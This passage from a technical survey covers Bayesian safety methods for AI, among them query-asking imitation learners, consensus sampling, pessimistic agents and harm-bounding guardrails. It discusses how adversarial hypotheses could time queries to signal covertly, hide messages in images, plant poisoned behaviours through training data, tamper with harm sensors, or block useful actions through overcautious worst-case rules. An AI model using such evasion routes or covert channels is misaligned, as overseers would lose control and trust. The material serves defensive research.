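Suppose the learner imitates an engineer who can leave a boiler alone, repair it or shut it down. It has three hypotheses about her, and α is 0.05. All three pass, since even the lightest has a weight of 0.1 out of a total of 1, which is above α.

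| | Leave alone | Repair | Shut down | Query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A, weight 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | |
| Hypothesis B, weight 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| Hypothesis C, weight 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | |
| Bayes mixture | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.11 | |
| Imitation learner | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |

If A is true and C is adversarial, a learner that samples from the mixture has an 11 per cent chance of shutting the boiler down, which the engineer would never do. The imitation learner can't shut it down, because A gives that action a probability of zero. C's only effect is to raise the chance of a query from 0.2 to 0.8. If the learner asks and the engineer leaves the boiler alone, the weights change to about 0.72, 0.26 and 0.02. C no longer meets the threshold, so the chance of a query is 0.2 the next time this situation arises.

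With α = 0.15, the learner would have dropped C at the start and asked less often. But it would also have dropped C if C had been true. A smaller α makes the learner safer but means it asks for help more often.

### What the theorems guarantee

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis. The chance that the learner keeps the true hypothesis at every step is at least 1 − α/w, which is 99.9 per cent if w is one in a million and α is one in a billion. The learner always keeps a hypothesis whose posterior weight is at least α, so it can drop the true one only if the inverse of that hypothesis's posterior weight exceeds 1/α. This inverse starts at 1/w and, as noted earlier, never rises in expectation, so the chance that it ever exceeds 1/α is at most α/w.

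While the learner keeps the truth, it never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If θ is the chance of a query, the demonstrator's own choices add at most θ times her usual probability. So for any action a,

P(a, with the learner in charge) ≤ (1 + θ) · P(a, with the demonstrator in charge)

These factors multiply over a run. If the query probabilities always added up to at most 5, no event could become more than e⁵ (about 150) times as likely as it would have been with the demonstrator in charge. An event that she would never cause therefore stays impossible.

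The bound on queries is

E Σ θ³ ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

where |A| is the number of possible actions and the sum runs over all steps, without end. The cube appears because the proof limits the squared disagreement among the kept hypotheses on data the learner sees, and it sees the demonstrator's choice only with probability θ. The bound makes queries rarer over time but doesn't make them stop. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the cubes would add up to less than 3, yet the learner would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

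Cohen, Hutter and Nanda combine these results to prove that events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the learner, on the runs where the learner keeps the truth. The query bound holds only on average, so a rare event might consist of exactly those runs in which the learner asks for help far more than usual, and the product of the factors 1 + θ is then large. The learner's probability of the event therefore falls only like a power of the logarithm of the demonstrator's probability.

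The theorem's guarantee is extremely weak numerically. With two actions, a true hypothesis with a weight of 0.1, an α of 0.001 and a run of only 100 steps, it guarantees that an event's probability stays below 1 per cent only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about e^(−800,000).

The learner in the paper's simulation made far fewer queries than the theorem allows. The demonstrator picks restaurants for three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, and a client leaves on seeing strong evidence that someone has the wrong idea of their tastes. The learner has about half a million hypotheses and an α of 10^(−14). Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it made an average of 487 queries, about 4 per cent of the recommendations, and no client left. If the hypotheses start with equal weights, the theorem's limit is about 2 × 10^50 queries in total. The paper leaves open whether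 a better proof would remove the limit's dependence on the cube of α.

Paul Christiano wanted a stronger guarantee, that catastrophe is at most slightly more likely than under the demonstrator. Cohen said in the discussion under his own post that he thought the approach could provide this, but he had not proved it. He was 75 per cent confident that the weakness was in the proof, not the algorithm.

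All of this assumes that the problem is realizable and that the developers can choose α well below w without knowing w. The results on unlikely events also require what the paper calls fairness, which means that an action has the same consequences whether the learner or the demonstrator chose it, and that earlier queries don't change the demonstrator's behavior.

### Kosoy's rule for yes-or-no predictions

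In the discussion under Cohen's post, Vanessa Kosoy sketched a rule for which the number of queries depends on how much weight the adversaries have. It covers yes-or-no predictions, with hypotheses that each predict a definite answer. The developers assume in advance a lower bound δ on the prior weight of the truth and an upper bound ε on the total prior weight of the adversaries.

At the start, the learner discards every hypothesis with a prior weight below δ. At each step, it adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict yes, and does the same for those that predict no. If one total exceeds the other by more than ε, or if all the surviving hypotheses agree, it gives that answer. Otherwise it asks the person. As explained earlier, the adversaries can't be responsible for a lead of more than ε.

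To count the queries, let T be the total weight of the surviving hypotheses. When the learner asks, the two sides differ by at most ε, so the heavier one weighs at most (T + ε)/2. The person's answer refutes one whole side, which leaves

T_new ≤ (T + ε)/2, or equivalently T_new − ε ≤ (T − ε)/2

Each query therefore at least halves the amount by which T exceeds ε. After about log₂(1/ε) queries, T is at most 2ε. From then on, each query still removes at least one hypothesis, because both sides had someone on them. Every hypothesis weighs at least δ, so at most 2ε/δ more queries can follow:

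queries ≤ log₂(1/ε) + 2ε/δ

Suppose the true hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe. The limit is 22 queries if the adversaries together have no more weight than the true hypothesis, and about 2,000 if they have a thousand times as much. Ordinary wrong hypotheses hardly affect the number of queries, however many there are, because the learner eliminates them in bulk.

Christiano agreed that this settles the number of queries when the person's behaviour is deterministic. He expected a count of order (ε/δ)² for probabilistic behaviour, where an adversary can make small shifts. He worried mainly that ε/δ could reach the factor of 2^100 from an earlier section. The limit would then be about 2.5 × 10^30 queries, far more than a person could answer.

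The rule also assumes that a predictor is safe if it uses no malign hypotheses, and that asking the person never makes a safe situation unsafe. Kosoy wrote that the second assumption "can and should be questioned". Another comment in the discussion casts doubt on the first, because a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if a different harmless hypothesis recommended each one.

### Demski's objections

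Demski uses "consensus algorithm" for any rule that acts only when an ensemble of hypotheses agrees. In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, he accepts the basic argument that if one of the top hundred hypotheses is honest and always at least as accurate as the rest, the malign ones can only agree with it or block the output. He then gives five reasons this may not help much.

Running a hundred hypotheses takes a hundred times as much computation as running one. For neural networks, Demski suggests that the number should depend on how often training produces a safe system: around 10 if this happens one time in ten, and around 10,000 if it happens one time in 10,000. Being 99 per cent sure of including a safe one would take about 44 independent runs in the first case and 46,000 in the second. Cohen replied that finding the MAP model already requires comparing many hypotheses, so the learner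 only has to store the runners-up. That is true of an idealized Bayesian, but as Demski answered, training a neural network gradually improves a single hypothesis, so there are no runners-up to store, and earlier versions of the same network are too similar for their agreement to mean much.

The figures of 44 and 46,000 also hold only if the runs fail independently. Demski thought they probably wouldn't, because whatever makes a training method produce a malign system once is likely to do so again. Cohen agreed that repeating the same training with different starting points wouldn't help much, but hoped that any search powerful enough to find general intelligence would have to generate diverse hypotheses along the way. Neither of them knew how to extract those hypotheses from a single network and compare them.

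Recent results on language models support Demski's concern, at least for honest errors. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tests a panel of four models from different families that answers only when all four agree. On competition mathematics problems, the panel answered 85 per cent of the questions and was right on 99.5 per cent of those. Its unanimous answers were right only 77 per cent of the time on GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and only 70 per cent of the time on the broad exam questions of MMLU-Pro. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) looks at medical questions on which repeated answers agree. The usual measures of agreement did no better than chance at telling a correct consensus from a wrong one. Checking whether the reasons behind the votes fit together, and whether the consensus survived counter-evidence, raised the score to 0.696 on a scale where 0.5 is chance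 and 1 is perfect. If ordinary mistakes can be this correlated, a hundred hypotheses may give much less protection than their number suggests.

The honest hypothesis may also drop out of the leading group. Demski considers it unrealistic to expect any hypothesis about a complicated person to always stay in that group, as the earlier example of Ted and Jerry illustrated. He estimates, very conservatively, that it would take 10^100 hypotheses to include an exact copy of one brain. Cohen pointed out that the theorem covers all steps at once, so the risk of losing the true hypothesis doesn't accumulate. But the theorem assumes that the true hypothesis is in the set to begin with.

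The two wrong coins from the section on misspecification show what happens otherwise. Suppose the demonstrator chooses between two actions as if by tossing a fair coin, and the learner's two hypotheses put the chance of the first action at 0.4 and 0.6. While the learner keeps both, the lowest probability either hypothesis gives each action is 0.4, so it asks for help a fifth of the time, and this rate never falls. After 10,000 answered queries, the odds between the two hypotheses are typically around e^40 to one, so the learner keeps both only if α is below about 10^(−17). After a million, α would have to be below about 10^(−176). Once the learner drops one hypothesis, it stops asking and acts on the other, which is wrong.

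Cohen answered that real systems have finite lifetimes, so a small enough α would retain the best honest hypothesis throughout. An intelligent learner could also generate new hypotheses, which would help with gaps of that kind. For instance, it could combine a hypothesis that correctly models a person's attitude to butter with one that correctly models her attitude to flowers. Nobody has proved a bound on the number of queries for a learner that adds hypotheses this way.

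Demski's most serious objection is that adversaries can decide when the learner asks. For example, they could make a self-driving car ask for instructions during an emergency manoeuvre. Cohen replied that the learner imitates whatever the person would do if called in at that moment. If she would crash, the honest hypotheses predict a crash, and the car crashes whether it asks or not. The developers could instead warn the person a few seconds before she may have to take over, and have the learner imitate a driver who is already alert. This seems a good answer to the example, but Demski's general point is that any query affects the world, and a clever adversary might choose one whose indirect effects are catastrophic.

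Cohen and Demski also disagreed about how much an adversary could achieve through the timing of queries. Each adversary can force only one query, because it loses its weight when it makes a false prediction. The timing of one query among a million steps conveys about 20 bits, and Cohen doubted that even a billion well-timed requests could cause human extinction. Random extra queries would add noise to the signal. Demski was inclined to treat any channel open to an intelligent adversary as exploitable. If a thousand adversaries coordinated perfectly, their thousand queries could convey about 11,000 bits, although any one that didn't cooperate could garble the message. The theorems don't resolve this disagreement, because the fairness assumption rules out the effects that worry Demski. Christiano raised the related possibility that many careful systems might all stop at once and wait for instructions.

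Finally, the learner may have to ask at any point in the future, because two short programs can agree for an extremely long time before they differ. Demski notes that for programs of up to a given length, the best general limit on convergence time is the busy beaver function, which gives the longest time that a program of that length can run before it stops, and which grows faster than any computable function. The developers therefore can't keep the learner in a safe training environment until it has finished learning. Cohen considered this a minor burden, because queries become rare and one person could serve many copies of the system. Answering takes little labour, but someone must remain available and competent to do it, perhaps years after the previous question.

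### Consensus sampling

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) applies a similar idea to complete outputs, such as a picture or a computer program. The method starts with k models, of which at least s are safe, though nobody knows which. The paper focuses particularly on harms that nobody can find by inspection, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. A model that hides such a message gives the image a far higher probability than other models do, and that difference is measurable.

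Their algorithm picks one of the models at random and takes a sample y from it. It then computes the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and accepts y with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities)

If it rejects y, it tries again, up to R times. If it rejects every sample, it abstains.

The three boiler hypotheses can serve as the models, with s = 2. They assign probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.8 to shutting the boiler down. The two lowest average 0.05 and all three average 0.3, so the algorithm accepts "shut down" one time in six (0.05/0.3). It accepts "leave alone" about 69 per cent of the time and "repair" 75 per cent. With R = 5, it abstains in about 2 per cent of cases and shuts the boiler down in 9 per cent. Picking a model at random and following it would shut the boiler down in 30 per cent of cases.

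With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm produces each output with the lowest probability that any model gives it and abstains the rest of the time. The imitation learner's step is the same, except that it queries instead of abstaining. In the boiler example, the algorithm gives the three outputs probabilities 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and abstains with probability 0.8.

The guarantee has a short proof. The chance of drawing y in one round is the average of all k probabilities. Multiplying by the chance of accepting it leaves the average of the s lowest, which can't be more than the average over the safe models. Adding this up over any set of unsafe outputs, and over at most R rounds, gives

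chance of an unsafe output ≤ R × average chance under the s safest models

This bound holds for every set of outputs, so it doesn't require a definition of "unsafe". If each safe model has a one-in-a-billion chance of hiding a message, the algorithm with R = 50 has at most a one-in-20-million chance of doing so.

The risk guarantee needs only one safe model, provided that s is set to 1, but an adversary can then make the algorithm abstain every time by giving zero probability to everything the others produce. To limit abstention as well, Kalai and colleagues need a majority of the models to be safe, and those models have to overlap. The overlap Δ is the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any safe model gives. It is one if they are identical and zero if they never produce the same output. The chance of abstaining is at most

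(1 − Δ/s)^R

With three models, two of which are safe, and an overlap of 0.2, this is 0.9^R, or about 0.5% for R = 50.

The same analysis bounds how much an adversary can communicate. The adversary's influence amounts to choosing which of R samples from the safe models to release, or releasing none, so it can convey at most log₂(R + 1) bits per prompt, or about 5.7 bits for R = 50. These bits can add up over many prompts.

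Kalai and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 image prompts with three sources. Two were ordinary copies of an image model, and the third hid a fictitious credit card number in each image. Picking a source at random would release a hidden number a third of the time, but the algorithm released none in 30 trials. It abstained in 37 per cent of the trials with R = 1 and in none with R = 4. This was about the easiest case possible, because the two safe sources had identical distributions and the adversary did not try to look like them.

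The outputs of different language models may overlap very little. If one model writes "colour" and another "color", no text containing the word can come from both, and such differences can accumulate over a long answer. Kalai and colleagues note that earlier experiments found little overlap even between models with identical training methods. They suggest steering all the models towards one standard distribution, for example by having large models supply hints to a small, trusted model that writes the answer. Short or tightly specified outputs should also overlap more.

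Adam Kalai (2025), in a talk on the work, *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, adds that the method suits harms an aligned model would almost never cause. If a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training, has a 5 per cent chance of working on current models, a guarantee of at most ten times that risk isn't very useful. Some jailbreaks also work on many models, whereas an attacker who plants a hidden trigger would have to plant the same one in several.

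### Versions that always answer

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often, and that colluding models can make things worse by giving safe outputs very low probabilities. It proposes a variant that keeps the rejected samples. If all R rounds fail, the variant takes the samples that came closest to acceptance and returns the one with the most support from the models that give it the highest probabilities. In the paper's experiments, the variant was safer and more useful than the original.

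The variant's risk bound has an extra term, the chance that all R rounds fail times the chance that the fallback is unsafe. This term is small only when the original would rarely have abstained. If three models never produce the same output, any rule that always answers must return something that only one of them would produce, and that one may be the adversary. Kalai and colleagues show that no rule that always answers can guarantee a risk below 1/Z times that of the safe models, where Z is the chance that their algorithm accepts a sample in a single round. If Z is 0.001, the factor is a thousand.

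*Defense via Consensus* (Narang, Tajdini et al., 2026) avoids the problem of long outputs by comparing models one token at a time. The method is meant to let a developer train a model on data from several suppliers without trusting any one of them. The developer trains a separate "teacher" on each supplier's data, starting each from the same base model. The teachers then jointly write new training answers. For each possible next token, the method takes the lowest probability that any teacher gives it, then rescales these minimums to sum to one. A fresh copy of the base model, the "student", learns from the new answers.

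In one experiment, two datasets both taught the model to end its answers with a joke, but one also taught it to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". In another, the datasets conveyed a liking for pandas or for eagles through lists of numbers that never mentioned either animal. In a third, the useful skill was classifying what a user wants, and the unwanted effect was bad medical advice. Narang and colleagues report that the students kept the shared skill and showed much less of the unwanted behaviour. Using a student also reduces the computation that Demski objected to, since only the student has to run after training.

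The method assumes that more suppliers teach the useful behaviour than teach any single unwanted behaviour. Averaging the teachers' probabilities wouldn't work as well, because when one of two teachers raises a token's probability and the other doesn't change it, the average keeps half the increase.

But rescaling removes the option of asking for help. Suppose one teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, and the other gives them 0.02 and 0.98. The lowest probability for each token is 0.02, so the imitation learner would query with probability 0.96. Rescaling instead gives each token a probability of one half. For cases like this, Narang and colleagues offer a second rule, which keeps the base model's probability for a token unless all the teachers move it in the same direction. This is a sensible default as long as the base model is trustworthy.

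## Guarding against the worst plausible hypothesis

A learner can choose an action that is acceptable under the worst of its leading hypotheses, instead of stopping to ask every time they disagree. This rule uses the posterior to decide which hypotheses are plausible but doesn't average their predictions, so a danger predicted by a plausible hypothesis with little weight counts as much as one predicted by the MAP model. An adversarial hypothesis therefore can't outweigh another plausible hypothesis's prediction of danger, but it can still block useful actions by predicting dangers that don't exist.

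### A pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, define an agent with an adjustable number β between 0 and 1. At each step, the agent ranks its hypotheses about the environment by posterior weight and keeps them from the top down until their total weight exceeds β. It then finds the lowest value that each policy has under any kept hypothesis, and follows the policy for which this is highest:

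choose π to maximize min V_ν(π), over the kept hypotheses ν

If β is below the weight of the MAP model, the agent acts on that model alone. As β approaches 1, it considers more hypotheses.

On its own, a pessimistic agent hardly explores. In the earlier example, the mixture agent tried machine B, which might give a reward of 1 or nothing, instead of always collecting 0.5 from machine A. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent keeps both hypotheses and always plays A, because if B gives nothing, even one try loses reward.

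Cohen and Hutter therefore add a mentor, a person or trusted policy that can choose actions for the agent. To decide when to defer, the agent draws one hypothesis about the environment and one about the mentor from its posteriors, and calculates the value of following the mentor if both were true. If that value exceeds the agent's pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, the mentor chooses the action. The agent also defers whenever its pessimistic value is zero.

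Suppose the agent is sure that the mentor always plays B, and the margin is drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. On Cohen and Hutter's scale, where values run from 0 to 1, always playing A is worth 0.5. The agent draws the generous hypothesis with probability 0.4, and under that hypothesis the mentor's policy is worth 1. The difference of 0.5 exceeds the margin with probability 0.25, so the agent defers with probability 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 at each step. The first time it defers, the mentor plays B and the resulting reward rules out the empty hypothesis.

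Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as its mentor, and that the chance of deferring goes to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. If the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and one with a reward of 0.5, the agent takes the better action more than half the time in the long run. These results require the true environment and the mentor's true policy to have positive prior weight, and they don't establish how long the learning takes.

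### Avoiding events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter's main safety theorem covers events that the developers may not know how to describe. Let E be an event that has never happened and that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. The agent's hypotheses then include a copy of the true environment, altered so that the reward is zero forever once E happens. Until E happens, the copy and the true environment make the same predictions, so the ratio c between their weights stays constant. As long as the agent keeps the copy, any action that causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers to the mentor.

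The agent is certain to keep the copy while its posterior weight exceeds 1 − β. That weight is c times the weight of the truth, whose inverse never rises in expectation, as noted earlier. This gives

chance that the agent itself ever causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β) / (c · w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. If the truth takes 20 bits to describe and the copy takes 30 more, 1 − β must be below about 10^(−17) to keep this chance under 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the truth gains weight before the agent takes over. If its weight rises to one half, 1 − β can be about 5 × 10^(−12).

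The copy resembles the punishing environment in the dogmatic prior, which kept AIXI on a foolish policy. Here the threat of zero reward is useful because it makes the agent avoid drastically new events. But the threat applies equally to harmless events, and the agent relies on the mentor to show which threats are false. Cohen and Hutter also acknowledge that one could run the agent only with very simple hypotheses.

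### A bound on the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* uses a similar idea for a guardrail, a separate check that blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high. The paper describes a case where several theories fit the data equally well and one of them is correct. A vote among the theories can miss a danger that only the correct one predicts, but the highest estimate of harm among them is always at least as high as the correct theory's.

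Real hypotheses differ in plausibility, so the rule must also consider their weights. For independent data, the paper picks the hypothesis g with the largest product of posterior weight W and predicted probability of harm. With enough data, the true hypothesis μ has the largest weight, and then

W(μ) · harm(g) ≥ W(g) · harm(g) ≥ W(μ) · harm(μ)

The first inequality holds because μ has the largest weight, and the second because g has the largest product. Dividing by W(μ) shows that g doesn't underestimate the true probability of harm.

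This guarantee holds only once the true hypothesis has the highest posterior probability, and the theorem doesn't establish when that happens. From then on, the MAP model is the true hypothesis, so its own estimate is exactly right. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the cautious hypothesis to the MAP model. Any advantage of the cautious hypothesis must come before that point.

If the data are not independent, the truth may never take the lead. But with probability at least 1 − δ, its posterior weight never falls below δ times its prior weight w. Since its product can't exceed the largest product,

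harm(μ) ≤ max [W(h) · harm(h)] / (δ · w), over all hypotheses h

This bound is often useless. If w is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, the right-hand side is above one unless every product is below 0.00005.

A stronger bound keeps only the hypotheses that pass the imitation learner's threshold α from the previous section. If α is less than δ · w, the truth is among them at every step with probability at least 1 − δ, and then

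harm(μ) ≤ max harm(h), over the kept hypotheses h

Keeping several hypotheses also helps when someone might tamper with the record of harm. Suppose one hypothesis describes actual harm and another describes what a sensor records as harm. They make identical predictions while the sensor works, so more data can't distinguish them, and the MAP rule may choose the wrong one. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both. If the hypothesis about actual harm treats tampering as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, false records would count against the correct hypothesis.

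### One action under each rule

Suppose an agent proposes restarting a pump in a chemical plant. The chance of a harmful leak is 0.01 under hypothesis A, which has a weight of 0.80; 0 under hypothesis B, which has a weight of 0.13; and 0.6 under hypothesis C, which has a weight of 0.07. The mixture's estimate is 0.008 + 0 + 0.042 = 0.05.

| Rule | Estimated harm | If the limit is 0.02 | If the limit is 0.10 |
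|---|---|---|---|
| MAP model | 0.01 | Allows | Allows |
| Bayes mixture | 0.05 | Blocks | Allows |
| Largest product of weight and harm | 0.60 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Worst kept hypothesis, α = 0.05 | 0.60 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Worst kept hypothesis, α = 0.10 | 0.01 | Allows | Allows |

With a limit of 0.10, the mixture allows an action that is more likely than not to cause a leak if C is true. This is reasonable if the weights are right, because only about five in a hundred such actions would cause harm, and the cautious rules would block all hundred to prevent those five. But if A is adversarial and C is true, the mixture underestimates the danger by a factor of 12.

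The α rule's estimate can change abruptly. With α = 0.10 the rule drops C, and its estimate then matches the MAP model's. The product rule keeps using C until C's weight falls to about 0.014. Posterior sampling would allow the restart 93 per cent of the time with either limit.

### The exploding bandit

The paper tests these guardrails on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has or lacks each of ten features, and its average reward is the number of features it has that are on a hidden list. Individual rewards vary around this average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent starts with equal weight on all 1,024 possible lists and tends to choose arms with high expected rewards. But if a single reward exceeds a limit, set at roughly the best arm's average reward, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The experimenters ran 10,000 episodes of up to 25 steps each.

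The cheating guardrail, which used the true list, had almost no explosions when it allowed only very small risks. It had many when it allowed risks of up to 0.1 per step, since a risk of 0.1 at each of 25 steps amounts to a 93 per cent chance of an explosion. The mixture guardrail had no explosions at low limits but many at higher ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

With α near zero, the worst-case guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little reward. With α near one, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values of α, it performed much like the mixture, sometimes with more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse. The product rule was about as cautious as the worst-case guardrail with a low α.

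The theorem is little help in choosing α here. Each list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so the guaranteed chance of not underestimating harm is 1 − 1,024α, which reaches zero when α is about 0.001. In a separate test, where the agent chose arms at random, the guardrail overestimated harm much more often than this guarantee requires. But with a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of arms with a true risk of 0.5, and its overestimates were for safer arms.

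The experiment gives no clear reason to prefer the worst case to the average. But its conditions favor averaging, because it contains no adversarial hypotheses and the true list starts with as much weight as any other.

### Scientist AI

A guardrail for real decisions would need a posterior over explanations of the world, which nobody can compute exactly. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose approximating it with neural networks. In their "Scientist AI", a world model generates causal theories with probabilities that match their posterior weights, and an inference machine answers questions by estimating the theories' average prediction. The system would have no goals of its own and could check the actions of AI agents that do.

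The proposal's case for averaging is that ordinary training can let a network ignore a plausible harm. If two explanations fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, the network can put all its belief in the other without lowering its training score. Training towards the posterior penalizes this. Averaging should also help with ambiguous instructions, because a system that commits to one reading may have chosen one with a loophole. A planner that relies on a single model may also pursue "false treasures", which are rewards that exist only because the model is wrong.

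The proposal also says this lets a guardrail reject an action that is dangerous under only some plausible interpretations. As the pump example shows, averaging may or may not reject such an action, depending on the limit.

The guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the average over hypotheses. It blocks an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the estimated log odds of harm by a set limit or more. Suppose the estimated probability of harm is 0.01 if the answer is withheld and 0.05 if it is released, a rise of 1.65 in the log odds. Under a minority hypothesis in which the second probability is 0.6, the rise would be 5.0. With a limit of 2, the guardrail would allow the answer, but a worst-case rule that kept the minority hypothesis would block it.

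The training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the network learns to explain what people say without imitating it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. The paper's main theorem then bounds the chance of ending up with a dangerous network:

chance of a dangerous network ≤ C · R

If randomly initialized networks are grouped by how far they are from the posterior, as measured by the training loss, R is the largest fraction of dangerous networks in any group. C is the most that training can multiply such a fraction. The argument depends on whether both numbers are small. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that could seriously harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 replies to each. If one network in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, only one network in 10^20,000 would make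 all 10,000. They stress that this is an illustration and that nobody can directly compute C or R in practice. Tests could show that R is large, but couldn't by themselves prove that it is small.

The theorem addresses networks that depart from the posterior, and it offers little protection if the posterior itself is malign. Danger is measured by the posterior's own probabilities, so if an adversarial hypothesis has most of the weight, a network that repeats its false reassurances can count as safe. The theorem is also meant for harms that require many coordinated errors, while the adversaries in earlier sections need only one well-timed error. The paper assumes that the hypotheses include a correct causal model and that the prior is neutral, and it does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

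Much of the system still has to be built. Bengio, scientific director of the nonprofit LawZero, told 80,000 Hours that the approach only requires changing the training objective and how developers process the data. The 2026 paper lists requirements for that processing but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) proposes the experiments that would test the paper's assumptions. LawZero's research page also describes an experiment in which researchers disturbed the internal activity of existing open models on one sentence, and the models could often identify which sentence it was. The result bears on whether models can detect that they are being trained, but the experiment doesn't test the Scientist AI design. LawZero (2025) announced a Gates Foundation grant for safety benchmarks and algorithms, and LawZero (2026) announced that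 NVIDIA had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale.

### The costs of assuming the worst

Under a worst-case rule, an adversarial hypothesis that passes the threshold can rule out any action by predicting harm from it. If it predicts harm from every action except one, it determines what the agent does. In the earlier example of a false threat, the threat needed over 44 per cent of the weight to keep a mixture agent on a policy worth 0.5. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 would stay on that policy if the threat had just over 5 per cent.

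As in the flood example, the agent then never gets the data that would refute the threat. The oracle paper lists this overcaution as an open problem and suggests using a mentor to demonstrate safe actions. Blocking an action can also be dangerous, as when a surgical robot stops halfway through an operation. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is safe, and say that cases where abstaining carries risk need a separate analysis.

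As with the imitation learner, the developers must choose α without knowing the truth's prior weight. For a truth of 20 bits and a δ of 1 per cent, α must be below about 10^(−8). For a truth of 1,000 bits, it must be below about 10^(−303), and the guardrail may have to evaluate an enormous number of hypotheses.

The guardrail can remain safe even when adversaries have almost all the posterior weight. In Christiano's example of an adversary with 2^100 times the weight of the truth, both the MAP model and the mixture follow the adversary's predictions. A worst-case guardrail with a small enough α still keeps the true hypothesis and blocks actions that it predicts are harmful. But the guardrail also keeps every adversary heavier than the truth, and any of them can block an action by predicting harm, so the system may be unable to do anything useful.

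An approximate posterior may also miss hypotheses altogether. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares training the world model to searching for mountains with only an altimeter, where the only way to be sure of finding them all is to visit every spot. If the search misses C in the pump example, the mixture's estimate falls from 0.05 to 0.009, and the worst-case estimate falls from 0.6 to 0.01.

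The worst-case rule therefore depends heavily on finding unlikely hypotheses. Even with random draws from an exact posterior, it would take 42 draws to have a 95 per cent chance of finding C, and about 300 million to have the same chance of finding a hypothesis with a weight of 10^(−8). The proposal suggests giving the system all existing scientific theories as candidates, which at least prevents it from overlooking what people already know. The oracle paper raises a further problem: the supervised agent might learn to find actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates.

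### When no hypothesis is true

The harm bounds and the pessimistic agent's guarantees require the truth to be among the hypotheses. With the two wrong coins, a worst-case rule would eventually trust one of them, as the imitation learner did. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and others have developed, addresses this problem by letting a single hypothesis be a set of probability distributions.

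The theory builds on credal sets, which are sets of probability distributions that are closed (they include their boundary) and convex (they include every average of their members). The agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) illustrates this with a red or black ball drawn from an urn, where the agent knows only that the probability of red is between 0.3 and 0.7. The agent would pay at most 30 for a ticket worth 100 if the ball is red, and at most 30 for the equivalent ticket on black. An agent with a single probability would value the two tickets at 100 in total. People often prefer to bet on an urn whose contents they know, which a single probability can't explain.

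For the coins, one such hypothesis is that the probability of heads is always between 0.4 and 0.6 but may vary from toss to toss. This is true of a fair coin, whereas both original hypotheses were false. Adding every mixture of the two original coins wouldn't be enough, because each mixture still assumes that one of them produced all the tosses. An agent with this hypothesis would never pay more than 40 for a ticket worth 100 on heads, however many tosses it had seen, so it couldn't become overconfident as the Bayesian learner did.

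A hypothesis can also describe only part of the environment. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that recommend one action in each situation, set a lower limit on how well that action turns out on average, and predict nothing about the other actions. This could help with another open problem from the oracle paper, that a complete theory of the world is too large to work with.

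The agent still has to learn which set is correct. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) compares the learner's reward with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, and notes that this is an easier standard than the best hypothesis in hindsight. Some infra-Bayesian agents use a-measures, which are more general and add a constant to the expected reward. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports that these agents get better worst-case results than standard reinforcement learning agents.

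Infra-Bayesianism makes it easier for a hypothesis to be true by letting it be a set of distributions, but the guarantee weakens as the set grows. A set that contains every distribution is always correct but gives no guarantee. Cohen and Hutter's agent becomes less cautious with experience, because the hypotheses it keeps come to agree about the results of its actions. An infra-Bayesian agent remains cautious about anything the true hypothesis leaves open.

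## Single networks, ensembles and Bayesian neural networks

The rules so far start from a list of hypotheses with posterior weights, which developers who train neural networks don't have. They usually train one network and act on its predictions. The closest most of them come to a Bayes mixture is to train several networks and average their predictions. Researchers have compared the two approaches on ordinary test data and on inputs and answers chosen to exploit the networks' errors.

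### Training as a search for the MAP model

A network computes its predictions from a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. (Engineers usually call them weights, but that word already has another meaning here.) Every setting of θ gives the data some probability, so every setting is a hypothesis. Training typically looks for the θ that minimizes

−ln p(data | θ) + c · Σ θᵢ²

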